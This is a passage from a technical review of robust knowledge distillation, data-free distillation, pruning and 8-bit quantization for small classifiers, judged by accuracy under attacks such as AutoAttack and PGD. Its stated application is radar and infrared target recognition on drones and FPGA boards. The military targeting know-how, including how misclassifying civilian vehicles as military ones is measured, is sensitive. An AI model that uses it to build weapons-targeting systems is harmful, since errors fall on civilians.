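With ten classes and an average confidence of 50%, λ is 0.2, so four fifths of the weight goes to finding disagreement. The confidence gap compares the two networks on the teacher's top class. If the teacher gives that class 90% and the student 50%, τ is 4. As the student's confidence approaches the teacher's, τ falls towards 1, which makes the soft labels sharper and harder to match.

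The results depend heavily on λ. For a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10, the best fixed value, 0.3, gave 24.21% accuracy under AutoAttack. A value of 0.5 gave 8.59%, and at 0.9 even clean accuracy was close to chance. A generator trained mainly on the teacher's feedback therefore makes poor training images. The adaptive λ gave 30.06%, and adding the adaptive temperature to the student's loss raised this to 32.14%.

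The student's loss in the paper is KL(*p*(*x̂*′)‖*q*(*x̂*′)) at temperature τ. In this formula the teacher labels the altered image, as in AdaAD, but the paper also describes its distillation loss as the same as ARD's, in which the teacher labels the clean image. The generator adds little computation. Training with it took about 14% longer than ARD and used about 6% more memory.

### The loss compared with real images

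*Out of Thin Air* trains its students only on generated images, except in a short trial of different temperatures. It uses the same teachers as Zi and colleagues' RSLAD experiments, so the RSLAD results can serve as the comparison with real images. All figures are accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Data and student | Teacher | RSLAD, real images | *Out of Thin Air*, generated images | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
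| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 53.08% | 51.49% | 32.14% | 19.35 points |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 53.08% | 50.17% | 27.90% | 22.27 points |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 30.03% | 26.70% | 19.19% | 7.51 points |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | 30.03% | 26.12% | 17.04% | 9.08 points |

The smaller student loses more on both datasets. The difference in loss functions explains only a little of the shortfall, since a MobileNetV2 trained by ARD with real images and the same CIFAR-10 teacher reached 48.34%. Zi and colleagues' MobileNetV2 reached 46.32% with real images and no teacher. For a developer who can have either a robust teacher or the original images, the images are the better choice.

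*Out of Thin Air* attributes the difficulty to the student learning less from each batch, because a robust teacher's output changes little from one image to another and generated images vary less than real ones. This is plausible, but the mathematical argument for it is loose. It uses the size of the teacher's outputs to measure how informative they are, but the teacher's probabilities add up to one whether or not they are informative.

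*DERD* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds a second teacher. The student learns about clean images from an ordinarily trained teacher and about altered images from a robust one, with both teachers using the same synthetic data. Because the two tasks can pull the student's parameters in different directions, DERD also reconciles their gradients. In a later comparison, it gave a MobileNetV2 student better clean accuracy than the *Out of Thin Air* method but lower overall robust accuracy.

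### Weak classes behind a good average

That comparison comes from *FERD* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which examines each class separately. *FERD* found that students tend to be weak on the same classes as their teacher, but that data-free distillation widens the differences between classes. The table gives its results for MobileNetV2 students on CIFAR-10. DFARD is the *Out of Thin Air* method, and DFHL is another data-free method, which uses images the teacher is uncertain about.

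| Method | Clean | AutoAttack, all classes | AutoAttack, weakest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFARD | 66.32% | 31.81% | 8.10% |
| DERD | 69.80% | 25.80% | 12.00% |
| DFHL | 70.83% | 32.58% | 13.70% |
| FERD | 78.34% | 38.06% | 20.30% |

DFARD beats DERD by six points overall but is four points worse on its weakest class, where the attack succeeds on 92% of the images. An engineer who compared only the overall scores would choose DFARD without seeing this weakness.

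FERD, short for Fairness-Enhanced data-free adversarial Robustness Distillation, changes both how many images each class gets and what the images are like. For the first change, it attacks the generated images and measures the teacher's margin on each, meaning its confidence in the correct class minus its confidence in the strongest wrong one. If *m̄* is the average margin for a class *c*, the generator then makes images of that class with probability

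$$P_c=\frac{\exp(-\bar m_c)}{\sum_k \exp(-\bar m_k)}$$

Suppose the average margins are 0.5 for tanks, 0.1 for armoured carriers and −0.2 for civilian trucks, so the attack usually succeeds on the trucks. Tanks then make up 22% of the generated images, carriers 33% and trucks 45%.

For its second change, FERD finds the teacher's internal features that a little noise easily disturbs, and trains the generator so that these fragile features do not all point towards the same few classes. When it attacks the resulting images, it also spreads the attacks across the possible wrong classes. An ordinary attack tends to push images towards whichever class is easiest to reach, so the student gets little practice against the others.

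Most of the benefit for the weakest class seems to come from changing the class proportions. Without this change, a ResNet-18 student's worst-class accuracy fell from 20.80% to 17.20%, while its overall accuracy rose by 0.3 points. With this change but neither of the other two, worst-class accuracy fell by half a point and overall accuracy by 1.3 points. A developer could get much of the benefit for the weakest class by changing only the sampling.

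For MobileNetV2, FERD's lead over the best earlier method is 6.6 points on the weakest class, or 66 of that class's 1,000 test images. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) reported 6.4 points in the preprint. The lead depends on the teacher, and it shrank to 0.4 points with a larger WideResNet-34-20 teacher and a ResNet-18 student. On CIFAR-100, the weakest tenth of the classes averaged only 2.30% for MobileNetV2, so FERD hardly protects them.

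The two versions of the paper also show why AutoAttack is the safer test. FERD's MobileNetV2 scored 52.55% under PGD in the preprint and 41.63% in the published version, while its AutoAttack score hardly changed, from 38.02% to 38.06%. The preprint's PGD test was probably too weak. The published results still have some small inconsistencies. ResNet-18 scores slightly higher on its weakest class under AutoAttack than under PGD, although AutoAttack should be the stronger attack.

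FERD narrows the gap between training on generated images and training on real ones. Its MobileNetV2 is about 12 points behind RSLAD's, compared with 22 for *Out of Thin Air*, although the teachers may not be identical. It is also about eight points behind the same network adversarially trained on real photographs without a teacher.

### When the weakest class is a civilian vehicle

A model with FERD's scores would correctly classify 38% of all images under attack. If civilian trucks were the weakest of its ten classes, it would misclassify four out of five truck images under attack. Even without an attack, FERD's MobileNetV2 misclassifies 36% of the images in its worst class.

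Mistaking a civilian truck for a missile launcher is much more dangerous than mistaking it for a bus, but both count as one error in robust accuracy and worst-class accuracy. Li and colleagues found that some errors are much easier to induce than others. Under attack, their student models were especially likely to assign images of class 0 to class 9, which in CIFAR-10's usual order means classifying an aeroplane as a truck. Developers should therefore publish the full table of true and predicted classes under AutoAttack, and set a separate limit on how often civilian vehicles are classified as military ones.

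FERD's weights don't account for these consequences. They give more images to any class with a low margin, whether it is a civilian truck or an obsolete tank. A developer could multiply each weight by the harm that a mistake would cause. This might lower robustness for other classes, but the developer could then choose that trade-off openly instead of letting the generator determine it.

### Images from a diffusion model

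A diffusion model is a generator that learns from images, not from a teacher. During training, it receives a real image *x* mixed with random noise *g* and learns to predict the noise:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,g-g_{\phi}\big(\sqrt{a}\,x+\sqrt{1-a}\,g,\;a\big)\big\|^2$$

The number *a* sets how much of the image remains, from almost all to almost none. The model makes a new image by starting with pure noise and removing a little of it at a time. A model trained with class labels can make images of a chosen class.

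In robust distillation, these images join the real ones in the training set. The teacher labels them, PGD perturbs them to attack the student, and the loss function stays the same. The diffusion model runs only on the training computer, so the drone's processor does no extra work. But this method requires some original images, so it suits a developer with too few images better than one with none. A diffusion model is designed to produce realistic images, whereas the generators in *Out of Thin Air* and FERD are partly designed to produce images that are difficult for the student.

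Large networks have benefited from generated images. The Gowal and Rebuffi teachers from RobustBench were trained partly on images from diffusion models that learned only from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs. The Gowal WideResNet-28-10 is over six points more robust than the somewhat larger Chen network, although their training differed in other ways.

Better teachers of this kind can still produce weak students, as the Gowal network did. But those students learned from the original photographs, so the result does not show how a small student would do if it also trained on the generated images. It could plausibly do better, because a student that rarely sees the same image twice has less chance to memorise the noise in it. Lee and Chung use such memorisation to explain the harm done by confident teachers.

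### Can a generator add information about an unseen target?

One objection is that a generator trained on 30 images of a vehicle has no information about the vehicle beyond what those images show. If they all show its front, the generator may produce a plausible but made-up back, which the student would then learn as if it were real.

The objection is right in principle, because Schmidt and colleagues' lower limit on the number of images still applies even if the generator makes a million images from the 30.

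Ordinary training does not extract everything that a set of images contains. The Gowal and Rebuffi diffusion models were trained only on the original training set, yet their images still seem to have helped, probably by filling in variations between the photographs, which makes memorisation harder. A diffusion model has many variations to fill in when it has 5,000 photographs per class, but with 30 it may mostly reproduce the originals with small changes, and the benefit could be much smaller.

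The objection fails when the generator can draw on other images. A diffusion model trained on thousands of vehicles might learn how a vehicle's appearance changes with viewing angle and apply this to a new vehicle. The data-free generators draw on what the teacher learned. On MNIST, Nayak and colleagues' student reached 98.77% clean accuracy with 24,000 data impressions, while an earlier method with 200 real digits reached 86.70%. Their teacher had learned from all 60,000 digits, so the impressions could carry information that the 200 digits lacked. They did not repeat the comparison under attack.

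The same ability creates a security problem. FERD's generator produces recognisable pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes from the teacher alone. It does this partly by matching the averages and variances of the training images' features, which are stored in the teacher's normalisation layers. If the training images are classified, their owner should check what a recipient could reconstruct before handing over the teacher. Removing these statistics would presumably make reconstruction harder, but would also make FERD less effective.

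### Radar and infrared images

Nayak and colleagues, *Out of Thin Air* and FERD all test robustness on digits, clothing or small photographs. None uses radar or infrared images, so their scores cannot predict how a student model would perform on radar images.

Some parts of these methods may need to change for radar. Nayak and colleagues point out that one popular way of recovering images from a teacher assumes that natural images are smooth. Radar images are covered in speckle, a grainy pattern caused by overlapping echoes, so enforcing smoothness would remove detail that real radar images contain. A generator trained to find images on which the teacher and student disagree could also produce images that no radar would, and a small student would waste capacity learning them. In infrared, the same vehicle looks different with a hot or a cold engine, and a generator can only reproduce the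 conditions that its teacher or its training images covered.

A first test could use MSTAR rather than classified data. A researcher could train a robust teacher on MSTAR, then distill one student using images from a data-free generator and another using the real training images. The difference in their accuracy under AutoAttack on real MSTAR test images, measured for each class, would show the shortfall for radar. A third student could be trained on 30 real images per class plus images from a diffusion model trained only on those real images. This would test the objection about unseen views if the real training images left out some viewing angles that the test set included.

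## What has been measured on radar targets and edge hardware?

Small radar classifiers can keep most of their robustness when developers prune them for an edge chip. The main evidence is ARMOR, a March 2026 study in which Wickramasinghe and colleagues adversarially trained three networks on radar images, pruned them and timed the smaller networks on hardware. Robust distillation seems to have no published test on radar images. The two closest experiments are on classifying radio signals, and neither distils a robust network into a smaller one.

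### How ARMOR shrinks a robust network

ARMOR uses two public radar datasets, MSTAR and FUSAR-Ship. The standard MSTAR split has 2,747 training and 2,425 test images. Wickramasinghe and colleagues took five ship classes from FUSAR-Ship, with only 500 training and 4,006 test images. They trained three networks on each dataset: AlexNet, an older general-purpose design; Attn-CNN, a small radar network that learns which features to emphasise; and Two-Stream, a radar network that extracts local and global features in parallel.

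Each network first went through adversarial training with ten PGD steps and a budget of 8/255. ARMOR then pruned it by removing whole channels. A channel is one of the feature maps that a layer computes, so removing it leaves a smaller layer that needs fewer calculations. The pruning repeats four steps:

1. For every remaining channel, estimate how much its removal would save on the chip. The user chooses whether to count operations, latency or memory.
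2. Estimate the channel's saliency, which is roughly how much the loss would change without it.
3. Remove the channel with the largest saving relative to its saliency.
4. Attack the pruned network with PGD-20 on a small set of images, and stop if its robust accuracy has fallen by more than 5% of the starting value.

With *g* for the saving, *z* for the channel's output and *c* for a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the priority of a channel is

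$$P=\frac{g}{S+c},\qquad S=\left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,z\right]\right|$$

Suppose removing one channel would save 10 microseconds and its saliency is 0.02, while removing another would save 30 microseconds and its saliency is 0.10. Their priorities are 500 and 300, so the first channel is removed, although this saves less time. The formula for *S* uses the loss on unaltered images, so a channel that matters only under attack could get a low saliency. The PGD-20 test in step 4 is the only direct check on robustness.

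After pruning, ARMOR trains the network adversarially for ten more epochs to recover some of what it lost. It then converts the weights and intermediate results of the main layers from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers, without further training. In the table, "before" means the adversarially trained 32-bit network, and "after" means the version pruned to reduce operations and stored in 8 bits.

| Data and network | Size, before → after | Clean, before → after | PGD-20, before → after |
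|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, AlexNet | 228.12 → 12.50 MB | 92.29% → 92.41% | 75.42% → 73.11% |
| MSTAR, Attn-CNN | 1.96 → 0.54 MB | 97.57% → 97.48% | 75.71% → 73.77% |
| MSTAR, Two-Stream | 1.01 → 0.18 MB | 94.76% → 94.06% | 83.79% → 82.47% |
| FUSAR-Ship, AlexNet | 228.12 → 17.88 MB | 44.96% → 44.56% | 39.04% → 38.99% |
| FUSAR-Ship, Attn-CNN | 1.96 → 0.66 MB | 54.52% → 52.75% | 42.36% → 40.74% |
| FUSAR-Ship, Two-Stream | 1.01 → 0.24 MB | 52.05% → 51.40% | 41.81% → 41.29% |

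Compression lowered robust accuracy in all six cases, but never by more than 2.31 points. These losses are hard to rank because, with 2,425 test images, chance can move a score near 75% by about 1.7 points either way. The compressed networks also had ten epochs of adversarial training that the originals apparently did not get, so the table may understate the loss from pruning.

### The smallest network was the most robust

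On MSTAR, Two-Stream was 8.37 points more robust than AlexNet before compression, although it has about 250,000 parameters and AlexNet has 57 million. Its parameters take less memory, but both networks need 236 million multiplications per image, so Two-Stream uses each parameter far more often. Parameter count is evidently a poor measure of capacity when designs differ this much.

Each design lost robustness when ARMOR compressed it, so the result doesn't mean that shrinking a network makes it more robust. The order of the designs also changes with the dataset. On FUSAR-Ship, Attn-CNN was slightly ahead of Two-Stream before compression and slightly behind it afterwards.

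All three networks are far more robust on MSTAR than networks of any size usually are on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, probably because MSTAR is an easier test. According to *FACTUAL* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2024), the radar pointed down at the vehicles at 17° for the training images and 15° for the test images. A network can therefore score well without handling large changes in viewing angle between training and testing.

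FUSAR-Ship is a harder test, and its scores are more difficult to interpret. Wickramasinghe and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to severe class imbalance. If one ship type dominates the test set, a network could reach 40% by favouring that type, and its answer would be hard to change with an attack. Accuracy for each class would show whether this happened. The FUSAR-Ship experiment, with an average of 100 training images per class, is also the closest that radar research comes to adversarial training with scarce data, but ARMOR did not vary the number of images.

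### Latency on a small board

ARMOR is designed for FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays), chips whose circuits a developer can reconfigure to suit one network. Wickramasinghe and colleagues ran two of the networks on the ZCU104, a small FPGA board with roughly the resources of a chip made for satellites. All the versions below use 8-bit numbers and MSTAR images.

| Network | Pruned to reduce | Size | Clean | PGD-20 | Latency |
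|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | Not pruned | 0.72 MB | 97.53% | 75.71% | 17.38 ms |
| Attn-CNN | Operations | 0.54 MB | 97.48% | 73.77% | 5.00 ms |
| Attn-CNN | On-chip memory | 0.50 MB | 96.74% | 72.87% | 3.97 ms |
| Attn-CNN | Latency | 0.48 MB | 97.15% | 70.76% | 3.33 ms |
| AlexNet | Not pruned | 57.03 MB | 92.02% | 74.72% | 2.55 ms |
| AlexNet | Operations | 12.50 MB | 92.41% | 73.11% | 0.82 ms |
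| AlexNet | On-chip memory | 9.20 MB | 92.91% | 74.47% | 1.29 ms |
| AlexNet | Latency | 9.85 MB | 91.63% | 71.59% | 0.49 ms |

The fastest Attn-CNN is five times as fast as the unpruned one but 4.95 points less robust. This loss exceeds ARMOR's limit of a 5% relative drop, which is 3.79 points here. This can happen because ARMOR checks the limit on a small set of images, before fine-tuning and conversion to 8 bits.

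The unpruned Attn-CNN classifies 57 images a second, but each image is a crop of 128 by 128 pixels around one target. Covering a scene of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes 64 such crops, or 1.1 seconds with the unpruned network and 0.2 seconds with the fastest one. These times don't include forming the radar image from the echoes.

File size is a poor predictor of speed. AlexNet is 79 times as large as Attn-CNN before pruning, yet it runs almost seven times as fast, partly because Attn-CNN needs two and a half times as many operations. AlexNet's measured times may also be too low, because they may not include all of the time spent loading its weights. The board has 38 megabits (under 5 MB) of on-chip memory, so AlexNet's 57 MB of weights have to come from external memory. Reading them in 2.55 milliseconds would require about 22 GB per second, which is a high rate for a small board.

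Two-Stream, the most robust network on MSTAR, has no published result on this board.

### Whether pruning saves time depends on the chip

Wickramasinghe and colleagues also compared a larger FPGA card, the Alveo U280, with a workstation graphics card, the RTX 6000 Ada. Neither would fit a small drone, but the comparison shows how much the benefit of pruning depends on the processor. The results are for 8-bit networks on MSTAR and give the time and energy per image.

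| Network | Graphics card, unpruned | Graphics card, pruned | FPGA, unpruned | FPGA, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 0.525 ms, 25 mJ | 0.492 ms, 28 mJ | 1.080 ms, 29 mJ | 0.438 ms, 12 mJ |
| AlexNet | 0.405 ms, 29 mJ | 0.395 ms, 32 mJ | 0.984 ms, 25 mJ | 0.219 ms, 6 mJ |
| Two-Stream | 0.379 ms, 20 mJ | 0.374 ms, 16 mJ | 0.426 ms, 11 mJ | 0.290 ms, 7 mJ |

Pruning made AlexNet more than four times as fast on the FPGA. On the graphics card, it made the network only 2% faster and slightly increased its energy use. The FPGA's circuits can match the number of channels left after pruning, while graphics card libraries handle irregular numbers inefficiently. ARMOR's headline figure of up to 68 times lower latency comes from comparing the compressed network on the FPGA with the uncompressed one on an ordinary processor. When both run the same compressed network, the FPGA ranges from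 no faster than the graphics card to about 2.4 times as fast.

Das and colleagues found that pruning language models made the stored models 21% to 49% larger, because the remaining weights no longer filled the blocks that the compressed file format uses. Pruning also raised latency on a Raspberry Pi by up to 3.4 times.

A distilled student avoids this problem if its design already has regular layer sizes. Many drones carry small graphics processors such as Nvidia's Jetson boards, so distillation might suit them better than pruning. Das and colleagues list a MobileNetV3, distilled from a larger ResNet-101 and stored in 8 bits, that takes 44.8 milliseconds per image at 3 watts on a Jetson Nano, using only the board's CPU. They also cite tests of six image classifiers in which conversion to 8 bits alone cut latency by 67% on a Jetson Xavier NX and 55% on an Orin Nano. These tests measured speed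 and power and did not involve attacks.

The MobileNetV3 figures come to about 134 millijoules per image. ARMOR's pruned AlexNet used 2.82 millijoules on the ZCU104 at a reduced clock speed, drawing about 3 watts while running. The networks and images differ, so the ratio is little help in comparing the chips, but either would be a small load for a drone that classifies a few targets a second.

### What pruning does to robustness

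Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, surveyed 26 methods for pruning robust networks. They write the problem as a search for a mask *m*, a list of ones and zeros that keeps at most *k* parameters:

$$\min_{\|m\|_0\le k}\;\sum_{i}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta\odot m,\;x_i+\delta_i,\;y_i)$$

Ordinary pruning leaves out the inner maximum and minimises the loss on clean images. Robust pruning is harder because it needs a more complicated boundary between the classes, and each removed parameter makes the network less able to represent one. There are far too many masks to try them all, so every method uses a shortcut, such as ARMOR's saliency scores.

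The survey distinguishes removing whole structures, as ARMOR does, from setting individual weights to zero. Zeroing individual weights usually preserves more accuracy for the same number of parameters, but ordinary hardware still multiplies by most of the zeros, so the model gains little speed. Of the 26 methods, 21 can zero individual weights and 13 can remove structures. Only nine had been tested with AutoAttack, so many published claims of robust pruning are based on weaker tests, as ARMOR's are.

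General studies disagree about how well retraining restores a pruned network's robustness. *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2024), from the University of Copenhagen, found that adversarial fine-tuning can make compressed networks about as robust as adversarially trained ones on several benchmark datasets. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) removed structures from an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned the network until it stopped improving. Robustness fell much faster than clean accuracy, even when the fine-tuning was adversarial.

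ARMOR's small losses are consistent with that finding, because ARMOR stops pruning as soon as robustness drops noticeably. Networks trained on MSTAR may also have more spare capacity than a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The two results suggest that moderate pruning is fairly safe, but that clean accuracy can't be used to detect when pruning has gone too far. On the ZCU104, the fastest Attn-CNN lost 4.95 points of robustness but only 0.38 points of clean accuracy.

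Pruning and distillation can also be combined. PwoA, one of the methods in the survey, prunes a robust network and then trains the pruned network to match the original's outputs. ARMOR could similarly replace its ten epochs of adversarial fine-tuning with ten epochs of robust distillation from the unpruned network. The teacher would already exist, and the finished model would run exactly as fast as the fine-tuned one.

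### What 8-bit arithmetic does to robustness

An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so each weight moves to the nearest one available. For a weight *r* and a step size *s*, the stored integer is

$$q=\mathrm{round}(r/s)+o$$

where *o* is a fixed offset. With a step of 0.02 and no offset, a weight of 0.137 becomes the integer 7, which the chip treats as 0.14. These small errors could in principle affect robustness either way. They may grow from layer to layer and add to the attacker's perturbation, or the rounding may wipe out a perturbation that is smaller than a step.

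Quantizing to 8 bits seems to have a negligible effect on robustness. Li, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and then quantized it. Its accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 46.43% with 32 bits, 46.58% with 8 bits and 47.84% with 4 bits, while clean accuracy fell by less than a point. The paper states that robustness declines with fewer bits, but its figures for this case show a slight rise. ARMOR's results on MSTAR are similar, with the three unpruned networks losing 0.38 to 0.70 points from quantization alone.

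Quantization-aware training, a common variant of the procedure, is much more dangerous. It keeps training the network while simulating the rounding, so that the weights can adjust to it. When Li and colleagues did this with clean images, the robust network's accuracy under attack fell to 0.03%. The same training with full 32-bit numbers left 0.00%, so the rounding did not cause the drop. Accuracy on clean images rose from 77.06% to 90.48%, so an engineer who checked only clean images would think the conversion had improved the model. Using adversarial examples in this training kept accuracy under attack at 47.36%.

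Li and colleagues also tested a form of distillation during the conversion, in which the 8-bit network starts as a copy of a robust one and learns to match it without any adversarial examples. Robust accuracy was 48.16% with all the CIFAR-10 training images and 45.65% with only 1% of them (500 photographs). A developer with few images could therefore convert a robust student for a new chip without losing much robustness. However, the network only had to keep robustness it already had, as in Shafahi and colleagues' transfer experiments.

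Very coarse rounding can make a network look more robust than it is. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) repeated an earlier experiment in which 2-bit rounding combined with a tanh function, which flattens large values, seemed to improve robustness. Adversarial examples made on a different network did more damage to the rounded network than a direct attack on it, which is a classic sign of gradient masking. With another activation function, both the masking and the apparent improvement disappeared.

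ARMOR's results contain one small anomaly of this kind. When Wickramasinghe and colleagues converted the pruned Attn-CNN to 8 bits on FUSAR-Ship, its clean accuracy fell by 1.47 points but its robust accuracy rose by 0.92 points. The rise could easily be chance, but they tested robustness only with PGD-20, so mild gradient masking is also possible.

### Distillation on radio signals

The closest experiments with distillation are on modulation classification, the task of identifying from a received radio signal how the transmitter encoded its data. Like radar recognition, it has military uses and relies on noisy measurements instead of photographs.

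Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Distillation for Robust Modulation Classification*, used a formula as the teacher. Each modulation *i* sends symbols from a known set of values *s*ⱼ. If the received symbols are *r*ₜ and the noise is Gaussian with strength σ, the likelihood of that modulation is, apart from constants that all modulations share,

$$f_i=\prod_{t}\frac{1}{|M_i|}\sum_{j}\exp\left(-\frac{|r_t-s_j|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

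where |*M*ᵢ| is the number of values in the set. Comparing the likelihoods of all the modulations gives a soft label. It is confident for a clear signal and uncertain for one buried in noise, whereas an ordinary label claims certainty in both cases. A working receiver doesn't know the channel well enough to use the formula, but a developer who simulates the training signals does.

The network learned to match the formula's labels for adversarially altered signals. The attack used seven steps of PGD, with a perturbation 20 decibels below the signal, or a hundredth of its power.

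| Training, with adversarial examples | Gaussian channel, clean | Gaussian channel, robust | Fading channel, clean | Fading channel, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 57.36% | 54.71% | 50.74% | 47.15% |
| Ordinary labels, misleading signals removed | 64.50% | 58.44% | 48.49% | 45.62% |
| Labels from the formula | 67.01% | 59.44% | 54.10% | 46.94% |

On the Gaussian channel, the formula's labels added 4.73 points of robust accuracy, but just removing the signals whose ordinary label disagreed with the formula added 3.73. On fading channels, where signal strength varies in transit, the labels improved only clean accuracy. Robust accuracy on these channels was 46.94% with labels computed for the altered signal and 45.07% with labels for the unaltered one. This bears on the choice between ARD and AdaAD, since it was better here to run the teacher on the same input as the student.

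Maroto and colleagues trained a network of normal size, so they did not test whether a small student can retain a large teacher's robustness. Their idea might still apply to radar, where a simulator of echoes could calculate how easily two vehicles are confused from a given angle and supply soft labels without a robust teacher network.

Baishya and Manoj (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Distilled and Pruned Deep Learning-based Wireless Classifiers*, used a smaller student but added robustness after distillation. They used ordinary distillation to train a student with 2.83 million parameters from a teacher with 10.07 million, on 110,000 radio signals with 11 modulations. In a second version of the student, they also set 96.5% of the weights in the largest layer to zero. They then gave both versions, and the same small network trained without a teacher, a short round of adversarial training.

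| Small network | Clean, before adversarial training | Clean, after |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 73.31% | 66.98% |
| Distilled | 77.97% | 75.61% |
| Distilled and pruned | 77.07% | 73.41% |

Under PGD with a perturbation as strong as the background noise, both distilled versions were about 20 points more accurate than the network trained without a teacher. That gain is far larger than any robust distillation has produced on photographs. The distilled versions can't have copied this robustness from the teacher, which had only ordinary training. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) found that ordinary distillation fails to preserve robustness, and proposes also matching the teacher's and student's input gradients so that their outputs respond similarly to small changes in the input.

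A shortcut in the training may explain much of the gain. To save computation, Baishya and Manoj froze the largest layer during adversarial training, so only about 126,000 of the 2.83 million parameters could change. The frozen layer came from distillation in two of the networks and from ordinary training in the third. The third network may have done badly because its frozen layer was worse, and adversarially training all the parameters could close much of the gap. In Goldblum and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, which trained the whole student on attacked images, a student with a non-robust teacher was less robust than one with no teacher.

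### Robust radar models that could serve as teachers or rivals

Wang and colleagues have already trained a robust radar model that could serve as a teacher. They trained a ResNet-50 on MSTAR by contrastive learning, which pulls the features of images from the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. For each image, they included a copy altered by PGD and a copy with three artificial bright points on the target, imitating reflectors that an opponent could attach to a vehicle. The network then learned to classify from these features. Its accuracy was 99.7% on clean images and 89.6% under PGD with up to seven steps at 8/255.

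That score is less than six points above Two-Stream's 83.79%, although Two-Stream was tested against a longer attack and has about a hundredth as many parameters. The two studies also prepared MSTAR differently. Wang and colleagues trained on 27,000 random crops of the original images, which also explains the figure in Fein-Ashley and colleagues' benchmark. If the gap is roughly right and distillation closed a third to a half of it, as on CIFAR-10, a distilled Two-Stream would gain two or three points.

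The choice of baseline could easily hide or exaggerate a gain of this size. Wang and colleagues compare their network with an earlier study's adversarially trained ResNet-18, which scored 60.47% on MSTAR both on clean images and under attack. The identical scores suggest that its training went wrong, and all three of ARMOR's networks did far better with the same basic method. A distilled student should therefore have to beat ARMOR's results.

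Developers can also search directly for a small robust design. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to vary the architecture, learning rate and loss weights of radar ship classifiers. Their search trains each candidate and keeps those with the best combinations of clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and number of parameters. *BLTOO-MFFL* reports better results than earlier search methods on FUSAR-Ship and OpenSARShip. Such a search could also supply the student for robust distillation, since ARMOR's results show how much the design matters.

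Other radar defences add components around the classifier. In *Robustness of Radar Intelligent Recognition Models Under Adversarial Samples Attacks*, Shen, Chen and Zhong (2026) worked with range profiles, which are one-dimensional records of the strength of a target's echo at each distance. They combined fast adversarial training of a lightweight network with a second network that cleans the input and a detector for suspicious results. On 6,000 measured samples of three kinds of air target, the combination reduced the attack's success rate to 9.2%, while clean accuracy fell by 2.1 points and delay rose by less than 20%. The result on measured data is promising, but an attacker who knows about all three parts could design an attack against them together.

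*Scattering-guided class-irrelevant filtering for adversarially robust SAR automatic target recognition* (2026) also cleans the input, using the target's brightest reflections to rebuild the image before classification. On MSTAR it achieved over 90% accuracy against weak perturbations and above 60% against stronger ones. The network that rebuilds the image must also run on board, so a fair comparison with a distilled student would count its computation as well as the classifier's.

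In radar papers, "robust" may not refer to adversarial attacks. *Light-ResKAN* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a radar classifier with 0.82 million parameters that reaches 99.09% on MSTAR, and describes it as exceptionally robust against speckle. Speckle is random noise, so robustness to it doesn't imply robustness to an attack.

### Object detectors

A classifier labels an image that has already been cropped around the target, while a detector must also find the target in the scene. For each of many positions, the detector outputs class scores and the four numbers that define a box. An attack can make it miss a vehicle, put the box in the wrong place or detect a target that isn't there.

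Ordinary distillation works well for radar detectors. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Information Purification for Lightweight SAR Object Detection*, filter speckle out of the teacher's features and separate the target from the background before the student learns from them. On the ship-detection datasets SSDD and HRSID, their student reached 60.2% and 51.4% mean average precision, 1.3% and 2.9% better than its teacher. These scores don't measure how well the student resists attack.

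No one seems to have tested robust distillation of a detector, on radar images or on photographs. The methods developed for classifiers match one set of class probabilities per image, and it isn't obvious how to extend them to detectors. Most positions in a scene contain only background, so a student that matched the teacher equally everywhere would use most of its small capacity on them. Researchers would also have to decide whether the attack used in training should hide real targets or create false ones.

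### The comparison that is missing

Nobody appears to have compared pruning and robust distillation on radar images at the same speed on the same chip. Infrared and aerial images may have received more attention, but the main robust distillation studies don't use them.

ARMOR provides most of what such a comparison needs. A researcher could build three small networks: a pruned copy of a robust teacher, a Two-Stream student distilled from the same teacher, and a Two-Stream network adversarially trained without a teacher. All three would run in 8 bits on the ZCU104 and be tested with AutoAttack instead of PGD-20. Each network would need several training runs because the expected gain is only two or three points and the MSTAR test set is small.

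The comparison should match the networks by measured latency. Mousavi and colleagues select their robust students by number of operations, but the times for Attn-CNN and AlexNet show that a student chosen this way could miss a latency target by a wide margin.
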